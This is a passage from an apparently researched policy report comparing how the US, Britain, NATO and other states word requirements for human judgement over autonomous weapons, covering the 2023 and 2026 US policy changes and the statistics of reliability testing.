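The January 2023 reissue kept the central rule almost word for word. The document grew from 15 pages to 24, with the flow chart and the working group among the additions, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change". The Arms Control Association thought the department wanted to make autonomous weapons easier to field by clarifying how to get them approved.

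Some of the smaller changes made the policy stricter. The 2012 version limited only the timing of attacks. In 2023, the U.S. Department of Defense also limited their geographical area. It now required reviewers to consider risks to non-targets, and weapons to be consistent with the AI principles it had adopted in 2020.

Other changes loosened the policy. The department added an exemption for defending drones and uncrewed vessels, and extended the one for defending bases to cover networked weapons located elsewhere. Testing and training measures no longer had to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, only to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do, which more accurately reflects what tests can show. The new waiver clause also dropped the 2012 rule that the legal review could not be waived, leaving the services' general duty to carry out legal reviews as the only protection.

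The department also dropped a 2012 instruction about lost communications. It required a semi-autonomous weapon aboard an uncrewed aircraft or vehicle to be designed so that it would not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact, including through enemy jamming. The 2023 text covers this only through its general rule that a weapon with an intended autonomous mode needs the review, unless another exemption applies. Jamming has since become an important reason for wanting autonomy. In 2025 Russia used a drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Just Security, could find and attack targets even where radio control was impossible.

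### One munition on both sides of the line

Suppose a US brigade wants to destroy enemy rocket launchers in a valley five kilometres long and five wide. It has a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one can fly for 30 minutes.

In the simplest version, the munition sends video to an operator, who taps on a launcher in the video, and the munition dives at it. Because a person selected the launcher, the munition is semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review, even if it loses contact after the tap and finishes the dive alone.

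Now suppose the valley blocks the video signal, but a reconnaissance drone photographed four launchers parked together in an orchard that morning. The commander orders an attack on those four. The munition flies to the orchard, switches on its sensor and homes in on one of them. This still counts as semi-autonomous because the four launchers are a "specific target group", like a particular formation of tanks. The brigade must use tactics that maximize the chance that only those four are in the sensor's view when it switches on.

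Finally, suppose that the reconnaissance drone found nothing. The commander knows that launchers of this model operate in the valley, but not where, and orders the munition to attack any it finds in the next half-hour. The aircraft, warhead and valley are unchanged, but a model of launcher is a type of target, not a specific group, so the munition now selects the target and becomes an autonomous weapon. Its developers need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) list this kind of use among the ways to employ autonomy, describing targets that the commander or operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon.

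Giving the operator an abort button would not remove the need for review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence and this is an attack. Review would no longer be required if the munition found a launcher, showed it on a screen and fired only after the operator approved, because the operator would then be selecting the target and the weapon would be semi-autonomous again. This is true even if the operator has three seconds to look and always approves.

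The review depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, not on how well anyone has judged the attack, and this produces an odd result. The commander who ordered the munition to hunt for launchers may have spent all day studying the valley and asking where civilians might be, while the operator with three seconds resembles the reflexive button-presser in the US government's own example. Yet only the commander's weapon needs the review. Closer scrutiny of the hunting version makes sense, because nobody would have a chance to notice if it mistook a tractor for a launcher. But some weapons that skip the review may involve less human judgement than some that go through it. Weapons that skip it must still meet the design rule, though the three officials don't check that they do.

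The brigade also can't avoid the review by changing a setting when it uses the weapon. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs approval even if a particular unit uses only the semi-autonomous one. Commanders need specific approval before using an exempt weapon in a way that requires review.

### The 2026 dispute over the line

Analysts disagreed in 2026 about whether the Pentagon should redraw this line. The CSIS paper described earlier proposed widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that assigns targets to a fleet of drones. The Just Security article recommended keeping the existing categories and clarifying them, starting with the term "specific target group".

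In its main example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of enemy tanks. Reconnaissance spotted the formation 20 minutes before the launch, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The article warns that if an attack then violates the law of war, it may be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

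One sensible answer would depend on whether anyone had kept track of the tanks. If a surveillance aircraft followed each tank as it left the formation, the drones would still be attacking what the commander chose. If the drones had lost sight of the tanks and were attacking any similar tank nearby, they would be selecting targets by type within an area, like the munition hunting for launchers. The Pentagon could add this distinction to the definition in a sentence or two.

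A second disagreement is over whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by what its owner allows it to do. Anduril, a US defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can find and track targets by itself and coordinate with other drones. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. According to Just Security, this makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous in practice. The directive supports that reading, since it takes into account how the department intends to use a weapon. However, a change of policy or software could then turn many semi-autonomous weapons into autonomous ones without any change to the hardware. The directive requires a new approval in that case, but the services would have to recognise that the weapon had become autonomous.

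It can be hard for outside observers to tell whether a weapon is operating autonomously or under human control. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

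The U.S. Department of Defense has also changed its definition of target selection. In 2012 it defined this as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged", but since 2023 the definition has been the "identification" of a target "for engagement". The new wording sounds less like a decision and more like something a recognition program does. But the directive also allows semi-autonomous weapons to identify "potential targets" for an operator. A program that gives an operator a single target marked as ready to strike could therefore be described as either selecting a target or identifying a potential one.

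The CSIS proposal would bring more of this software under the directive, with the advantage of covering systems in which the important choices happen on a server and the drone only carries them out. Just Security raised concerns about the same development and suggested that the Pentagon clarify how it would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. Clarifying the target-group definition is easier and would help with the tank formation, but it would do little about those agents.

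### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI deliberately and that its AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It must also fit the memorandum's general policy on AI.

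The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment" and mentions "human oversight" only once, in a complaint that America's competitors use AI with little regard for it. It instead requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", which could mean stopping an attack or fixing the software after one. It also requires commanders to remain accountable, but the obligations listed in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not the use of force.

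The memorandum doesn't order the department to remove human judgement from the directive. The department could keep the central rule and comply, or weaken it and probably still comply. Officials who find the senior review slow can cite the memorandum's call for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", while those who want to keep the review can cite its promise of "rigorous oversight".

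The directive went more than ten years without a major revision, so reviewing it every year is a big change. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. But weapons take years to develop. If the standards change annually, a weapon that officials approved for development under one version may have to meet a different version before fielding.

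Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks, and asked how the department would reduce them if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. Most of the letter's six questions are about consequences for the United States and its allies. Gallego asked how the department would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly fire, how it would protect civilians in countries that host US troops, and whether enemies might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an accident so that an ally would close its bases to US forces. These concerns might persuade a Pentagon eager to move fast, but none of the six questions is directly about what will happen to the human-judgement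 rule. Gallego requested answers by 26 June, and told NOTUS about a week after sending the letter that he had received none.

Horowitz was less concerned about the update because he trusted the armed forces to want weapons that work. His argument is reasonable for malfunctions, since soldiers don't want a weapon that may malfunction and hurt them. It is less reassuring about judgement, because a weapon can work perfectly and still be used in an attack that nobody has thought through.

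The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version. The department may have finished a new text without releasing it, because the memorandum orders it to issue an update but does not mention publication. Under the memorandum, a classified annex was also due by the same deadline.

Meanwhile the department has been trying to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The officials wrote that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

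### The Senate's attempt to put the rule into law

A statute would limit how far the Pentagon could rewrite its own policy. On 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill, which contained rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

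The bill repeats the directive's vague phrase but attaches it to a stronger duty. The directive's central rule requires a weapon to make judgement possible, whereas the bill would require the department to make sure that its people exercise it. The operator who approves every target in three seconds would be a problem under the bill even if the weapon's design were perfect.

The committee also tried to make the phrase more specific. Weapons would have to let human operators supervise them, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. Read literally, these conditions would rule out some weapons that the directive permits, such as a munition that searches for targets with no link to its operator. The bill does not describe what human judgement itself would look like, as NOTUS pointed out,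 so the meaning of "appropriate" would remain as open as before.

Other provisions would write the senior review into law and create a repository for reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed banning in a separate bill.

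Most of the text came from Democrats. It largely followed a bill that Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, and the rest of the draft helps explain why. In it, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems.

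The House of Representatives passed its own defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two bills, but the chambers still had differences to resolve, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Negotiators often cut or rewrite a committee's provisions at this stage, so the June wording on human judgement may differ from what Congress finally enacts.

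## How other armed forces and NATO word the requirement

Other armed forces have borrowed the word "appropriate" from the American wording more readily than the word "judgment". Britain requires human involvement, NATO requires judgement and care, and Australia requires individual accountability. China and Russia both endorse human control, but China would ban almost no weapon that anyone is likely to build, and Russia leaves each state to decide what control means.

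### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating parameters beforehand. The ministry thought that always requiring live supervision could be a mistake. For example, a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons may need its defences to open fire faster than any human could react.

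The loitering munition in the previous section, which hunts rocket launchers in a valley for half an hour without a video link, could therefore meet the British requirement. The commander's involvement would be choosing the valley, the half-hour and the type of launcher.

Britain also states that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. The weapons it calls unacceptable are those that attack "without context-appropriate human involvement", and the ministry decides case by case what involvement is appropriate. The promise therefore excludes only weapons whose human involvement the ministry itself considers inadequate. The ministry's ethics panel helped with the general principles but had no part in this policy on autonomous weapons.

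In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the government's recognition that there is a line machines should not cross, but complained about the lack of detail. In September 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the ministry would explain the phrase so that officers had guidance on which weapons and uses were acceptable, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). Campaigners still make this complaint. According to Computer Weekly, Drone Wars UK, which researches and campaigns on military drones, calls the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

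### Human-centricity is about effects

The first of Britain's five AI principles, human-centricity, requires the ministry to assess and consider an AI system's good and bad effects on people, from development to disposal. Despite its name, the principle does not require human control.

A gun that guards a harbour could fire at attacking speedboats by itself and still satisfy human-centricity. Officials would have met the requirement if they had studied the gun's likely effects on sailors, fishing crews and the attackers, and concluded that it would kill fewer bystanders than tired gunners would. The ministry even wrote that there may be "a strong ethical case" for an AI system that leads to a more ethical outcome.

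The harbour gun would meet the second principle, responsibility, less easily. That principle calls for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised", and the ministry's explanation adds that "the ability to exercise human judgement" over a system's outcomes is essential. The principle also requires accountability for those outcomes. The Pentagon's lawyers had cut the word "accountability" from the American principles two years earlier.

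Unlike the American list, human-centricity requires the ministry to treat "targets of military action" with respect, as well as its own staff and civilians. Rules issued in 2024 require staff to identify every group a system affects and to consider matters such as health, food and access to information. They distinguish harmful effects from intended military ones, so the death of an enemy soldier doesn't by itself count against a weapon. Staff should still show that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider harm.

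The fifth principle requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The 2024 rules define robustness as a system's ability to respond appropriately to inputs outside its intended design. The Pentagon's principle requires only safety, security and effectiveness within defined uses.

### The 2024 rules

Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), sets out the UK Ministry of Defence's rules for AI. The rules apply to everything from targeting software to personnel programs, and use "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

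The British defence ministry bases its policy on the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", which it says people exercise through context-appropriate human involvement. POST, the British Parliament's research office for science and technology, accordingly describes the country as having a "meaningful human control" policy. Campaigners who use the phrase want a person to have the time and power to intervene in an attack, whereas the ministry can achieve its version by setting parameters beforehand.

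Every project must state, for each context in which the system will operate, where humans are involved and who is responsible. If the army moved a weapon from open desert to a city, staff would have to answer both questions again.

Who must approve a system depends on its ethical risk, which officials rate by how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or occasionally a minister, must approve systems rated "critical" or "severe". "Major" risks go to a department-wide committee, and individual services and commands handle the rest. The ministry also gives special attention to AI in weapons.

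A system that gives an officer three seconds to approve each target would not have to go through the American senior review. In Britain, it could be referred to the top of the ministry if officials rated it dangerous enough. However, they base that rating on the risk that remains when safeguards work as intended, and with a new system nobody may yet know whether the safeguards do work that way.

The rules are less strict than their repeated use of "must" suggests. A cover note describes them as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools don't exist yet, and instructs teams that cannot comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The ministry also declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, arguing that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and that people could probably find a responsible way to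 deliver most ideas. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the rules. The ministry promised to review them at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

### Britain reconsiders in 2026

In May 2026 UK ministers were re-examining whether people must always choose the targets of lethal weapons, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, indicated that machines might make the choice in exceptional circumstances, and some officials wanted to make human involvement optional. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quoted one official as arguing that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop" and reported that other NATO countries were having similar debates.

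The UK's 2022 policy never required a person to choose each target. Its wording already allows a jammed drone to pick out tanks within limits that a commander has set. Making human involvement optional would change the policy, because it would remove even the duty to set limits. MiGFlug's *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire*, an aviation blog post, reports that under the government's 2026 Defence Investment Plan at least some weapons will make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike. If that is right, the plan makes public something the 2022 policy already permitted.

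The ministry's targeting staff have used blunter language. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from a London defence think tank, quotes slides from a March 2026 industry day on the Digital Targeting Web, a planned network linking British sensors, commanders and weapons. One of the network's principles is "automation by default, human by exception", whereas in 2022 the ministry had called teams of humans and machines its "default approach". According to another slide, legal and ethical checks must "accelerate tempo, not constrain it". RUSI objected that extra checks add time and so cannot speed up targeting.

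The first slogan may refer to moving data around, not to approving strikes. POST describes the network as decision support, and in one of its examples people at a headquarters confirm that drones are attacking a base before ordering a jet to shoot them down. But RUSI considers a case in which a drone checks a target found by satellite and sends the coordinates straight to an artillery unit, with no human involved. RUSI found that the people who will use the network often don't share an understanding of how their jobs will change.

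### NATO's six principles

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The alliance revised its AI strategy in July 2024 and kept these principles.

Much of NATO's wording is American, but NATO does not specify who must exercise judgement and care. The Pentagon's list assigns that duty to "DoD personnel". In NATO's version, AI applications "will be developed and used with appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply". The judgement could be a pilot's, a general's or a software engineer's, and each member state decides which.

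The vague wording of NATO's principles suits an alliance whose members own nearly all the weapons and have different policies on using them. The principles contain no separate rule for weapons. Under governability, the same standard of "appropriate human-machine interaction" applies to weapons and office software. NATO is somewhat stricter than the Pentagon on reliability because it restored "robustness" to the list of qualities to test.

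NATO's principles are a political commitment, and the alliance cannot punish a member that ignores them. They matter more directly for systems the alliance itself uses, such as its version of Maven, the American targeting software. A NATO review board is developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which could give members a common test even though they word the requirement differently.

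### France draws a line between full and partial autonomy

France has promised to give up fully autonomous lethal weapons, which its Defence Ethics Committee defined as weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond the limits people set for them and can decide on lethal action without any assessment of the situation by military command. France still allows partially autonomous weapons, which have some decision-making functions but stay within a framework set by commanders.

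By this definition, the launcher-hunting munition is only partially autonomous. It selects its target, but the commander assessed the situation and set limits that the munition can't change. The United States would call the same munition an autonomous weapon and send it for senior review. When a French minister promises never to use fully autonomous weapons, an American listener may therefore think the promise covers far more weapons than it does.

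France's distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons protects the chain of command well. It protects civilians in the area during a mission less, since the committee's definition doesn't specify how small or short a mission must be. The committee's conditions for partially autonomous weapons address this in general terms. Commanders must define the mission's limits, and the weapon may not take on a new mission without their approval. In 2022, France, Germany and five other European countries proposed the same division to the UN. They wanted to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest.

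### Australia's individual accountability

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) commits the country to a risk-based approach that "preserves individual accountability" for decisions and outcomes involving AI. Its three obligations are lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls.

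Accountability concerns who answers for an attack, which may differ from who thought about it. A commander who approved a strike on a program's advice remains accountable even if there was no time to consider the advice. Australia addressed human judgement separately, in a 2019 paper for the UN talks. The paper describes Australia's "system of control", in which people shape the use of force at many stages, from design and legal review through training and rules of engagement to the attack itself.

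An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, argues that the new policy leaves a practical gap. Its author, writing as someone who has "been in the room", finds no published standard for an Australian commander who must act on an AI recommendation within seconds. The article calls for a published matrix that would set a procedure for each combination of targeting phase, speed of attack and AI role. It doesn't propose adopting meaningful human control as a separate doctrine, partly because Australia has to fight alongside American and British forces.

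### Japan, India and Israel

Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for the research and development of AI-equipped weapons. They sort the weapons by how much the AI influences their destructive power. High-risk projects must pass a legal and policy review before development, and the ministry will not develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. Officials must also make human responsibility clear and ensure that operators understand the equipment. The guidelines do not cover how units use the weapons after receiving them.

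India's armed forces published a framework for trustworthy AI in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. None of them is about human control, so an autonomous weapon that was accurate, secure and well documented might satisfy all five. India has argued at the UN that the existing law of war already holds people responsible, and that a new treaty would be premature.

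Israel has told UN delegates that people apply judgement throughout a weapon's life, including during design and testing. On that view, an engineer's choice two years before a strike counts as part of the human judgement behind it. In 2024, after press reports about its use of a program called Lavender in Gaza, the Israeli military said its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", according to The Cove. It added that its directives require analysts to verify independently that targets meet the legal definitions. That duty is stricter than most wording other countries have published, but Israel has not published the directives, so outsiders can't see how much time or evidence they require.

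### China and Russia

China told the UN in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its working paper that year gave such weapons five characteristics: they are lethal; no human intervenes or has control during the whole process of carrying out the task; nobody can stop them once they have started; they kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets; and they learn from their surroundings, expanding their abilities beyond what people expected. A second paper in 2022 called weapons of this kind "unacceptable".

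Most analysts read the list as cumulative, meaning a weapon must have all five features to count, so the ban would cover very few weapons. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon that ignores its target and can't be stopped. A manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch or by freezing the software before delivery.

The 2022 paper also described "acceptable" autonomous weapons. These may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Read literally, this is stricter than the American directive, which permits weapons that nobody can recall. The launcher-hunting munition falls between China's two groups. It distinguishes between targets too well to count as unacceptable, but it isn't acceptable either, because it has no radio link and nobody can suspend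 it. China has not published internal rules comparable to Directive 3000.09, and it is hard to tell whether its armed forces apply the distinction.

Russia is more open about wanting to decide for itself how to control autonomous weapons. In its papers for the UN, it accepts that people must retain control over them, but holds that each state should choose the form of control and that existing law is sufficient. The possible methods it lists are similar to the British and American ones. They are limits on targets, duration and area, better reliability, and the ability to deactivate a weapon. However, Russia would allow either a human operator or a higher-level control system to intervene, so the supervisor could be another machine.

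Russia's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon also covers only uncrewed equipment "other than ordnance". A loitering munition that destroys itself on impact is arguably ordnance, so the definition could exclude one of the most common kinds of armed drone.

### The declarations that states signed together

The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023 and reissued it that November after consulting other governments. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China, Russia and India had not.

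Under the February text of the US declaration, personnel were to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment". The November version kept "appropriate care" but dropped the reference to levels of human judgement, the United States' own central phrase. It does call for training that lets people make "context-informed judgments" about using AI systems. It also removed a commitment to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The remaining measures include legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence systems, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

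The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, 61 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action. China attended but did not endorse it. The Blueprint calls for states to maintain "appropriate human involvement", including measures on "human judgment and control over the use of force". That wording combines the American term, "judgment", with the campaigners' term, "control", so a government can endorse it while caring about only one of them.

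The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its text, a non-binding set of 20 principles that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

### The wordings compared

| State or text | Key phrase or commitment | Person it names | When that person acts | Binding force |
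|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Commanders and operators | Before or during the attack | Internal order |
| Britain, 2022 and 2024 | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Nobody in the phrase; each project must name who is responsible | When setting parameters, or during the attack | Ministry policy with some compulsory steps |
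| NATO, 2021 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Nobody | During development and use | Political commitment |
| France, 2021 | No fully autonomous lethal weapons | Military command | When setting the mission, and again if it changes | Government policy, based on an advisory opinion |
| Australia, 2026 | "individual accountability" | The accountable individual | Not specified | Department policy |
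| Japan, 2025 | No lethal weapons without human involvement | Reviewing officials and operators | Mainly before development | Ministry guidelines for research |
| India, 2024 | None on human control | Nobody | Not specified | Armed forces' framework |
| Israel | Human judgement throughout a weapon's life | Analysts, for target verification | From design to attack | UN statements and unpublished directives |
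| China, 2022 | Weapons always under human control | "Human beings" | At any time, to suspend the weapon | Diplomatic position |
| Russia | Human control in a form each state chooses | An operator, or a higher-level control system | Before or during the attack | Diplomatic position |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | "appropriate care" | "Relevant personnel" | During development, deployment and use | Non-binding |
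| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | "appropriate human involvement" | Humans in general | During development, deployment and use | Non-binding |

### What allies lose when their phrases differ

The Cove's article describes an Australian commander in a coalition headquarters. A partner country's AI model recommends a strike. That partner's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, spent 16 hours building the picture of the target. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the Australian legal officer. The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" With no training for this situation, the commander improvises a check, puts a question to the partner's staff and authorises the strike. The strike goes well, which the article attributes to luck.

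Distinction, proportionality and precautions bind all the allies, through treaty or custom, but the allies lack a shared understanding of what work goes into a recommendation. If an American officer reports that a target received an appropriate level of human judgement, an Australian can't tell whether an analyst studied it for an hour or a commander approved the whole category the day before. Each country could follow its own policy and still assume that the other had done the checking.

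British rules partly address the sharing of AI between countries. When Britain uses another country's AI, a senior officer "must" be satisfied that it meets British policy. When Britain shares its own AI with an ally, the officer only "should" be satisfied, "as far as possible", that the ally will use it in line with that policy. The stricter rule for foreign AI makes sense legally, because Britain answers for its own attacks. But a model that British engineers built for use under close supervision could end up with an army that supervises it loosely.

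Differences between allies' systems also cause practical errors. RUSI warns that one ally's software might flag a strike on a building as too dangerous to civilians, while another's, working from separate data, marks the building as a legitimate target. It also warns that allies might waste scarce missiles by attacking the same target twice. It wants allies to align their targeting policies and procedures now, before a war.

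Coalitions have managed disagreements over targets before. During the Kosovo campaign, NATO members argued at length over whether to bomb Serbian infrastructure or concentrate on Serbian forces. National representatives have also often been able to keep their own country's forces out of strikes they opposed. But this depended on having time to object, and RUSI expects a major European war to involve hundreds of strikes a day, with junior commanders deciding many of them.

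Each government decides for itself what "appropriate" means, so agreeing on one phrase would not solve this problem. The Cove suggests a smaller step that a unit could try on its next exercise. Before any AI-recommended strike, the operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and where its data came from, and the commander would acknowledge each item aloud. A separate flag would mark targets from a partner's system or from a recently updated model. Allies could exchange that information without first agreeing on how much human judgement is enough.

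## What reliability means and how it is tested

In The Cove's proposed drill, an operator reads out a confidence score before each strike that AI recommends. The software produces that score itself. To judge how far to trust it, a commander needs to know how often the software was right in tests and whether the test conditions resembled those where it is now being used.

### Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability

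The June 2026 memorandum that ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 requires national security AI to have four qualities, and the White House defined each one. The table illustrates them with a drone that searches for tanks.

| Quality | Definition in the memorandum | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions" | The drone finds tanks over open desert in daylight, as its makers promised |
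| Robustness | Maintaining "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions | It still finds most of them in fog |
| Steerability | People can "shape the internal behavior" of the system so that it pursues given objectives | Its developers can make it ignore tanks that have been knocked out |
| Controllability | People can monitor the system's operation and results, and correct it | An operator sees it closing in on a tractor and calls it off |

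A drone that always works over desert and never in fog is reliable for desert use but not robust. Steerability, which has no counterpart in the Pentagon's 2020 principles, matters most for systems that learn from data, because engineers can't look up the line of code that makes such a system select one target over another.

Every machine eventually fails, so a usable reliability requirement needs a numerical limit, such as one failure in 1,000 attacks. The memorandum, the principles and the directive don't include one. A requirement also needs to specify the operating conditions, because a claim that a drone is 98% reliable means little without the terrain, weather and enemy it applies to.

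The 2020 reliability principle requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses "across their entire life cycles". The Pentagon's lawyers had weakened the link to operating conditions in the advisory board's text. The memorandum restores that link and goes further than the board did on robustness.

General-purpose language models fit the principle badly because people can use them for almost any task. The department would have to define and test each use separately, since a model that summarises intelligence reports well may still be bad at choosing targets. The AI company Anthropic has argued that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

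### The directive's rules on testing

Directive 3000.09 requires verification, validation and realistic testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. In ordinary engineering usage, verification checks that a system was built to its specification, and validation checks that it does the job its users need. A drone could pass verification but fail validation if its users need it to work in snow and the specification left that out. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the weapon. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions like those of combat.

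The U.S. Department of Defense requires weapons to work as expected "against adaptive adversaries" who use feasible countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour, check that the weapon can survive cyber-attacks, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Under the department's directive, a weapon also fails if a decoy fools it or an operator misreads a confusing screen, even if every component worked.

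The department accepts some risk of failure. It aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and it specifies that this doesn't mean "never engaging targets". This is sensible, because a weapon that never fired would be safe but couldn't carry out the mission. Someone still has to decide what is acceptable. The directive ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of a mistake, so a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea could pass on weaker evidence than a munition that searches for vehicles near a town.

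Testers must confirm that AI is robust "according to design requirements", which is a narrower rule than it sounds. If those requirements don't include working in snow, a test in fine weather could satisfy the rule, though the separate demand for realistic conditions might still require a test in snow.

Like the senior review, these testing rules don't cover stand-alone software that only recommends targets. Such software still has to meet the shorter and vaguer 2020 principle.

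### How many successful trials are enough?

If the Pentagon wanted a munition to fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks, testers would need to know how many tests in a row without a failure they must run before they can stop.

If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, each trial would succeed with a probability of 0.999, and n trials in a row would all succeed with a probability of 0.999ⁿ. The testers want a run of successes so long that a munition this bad would achieve it less than 5% of the time:

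0.999ⁿ < 0.05, which gives n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Dividing three by the number of failure-free trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence level, so thirty firings without a failure leave open a rate of nearly 1 in 10. If one trial fails, testers need about 4,700 in total to have the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

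A loitering munition destroys itself when it hits, so 3,000 live trials would use 3,000 munitions. Simulation is much cheaper, and the directive encourages using it to test software changes. However, a simulation includes only the conditions its programmers thought of.

The trials also need to be independent. Three thousand flights in one week, over one desert range, against the same ten vehicles, are closer to a few trials repeated many times. They would give testers good evidence about how the munition performs on that range in that week, but much less about how it performs elsewhere. For example, they could not reveal whether it mistakes snow-covered tractors for rocket launchers.

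### What happens when conditions change

Recent research suggests that changes in conditions can greatly affect reliability. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO tested one image classifier on 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos filmed in Ukraine. The classifier had to sort the vehicles into types such as military trucks and self-propelled artillery. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The researchers link the variation to video quality. An army that had tested the classifier only on the third video would expect about one mistake in eight, but would get more than one in two in conditions like those in the second.

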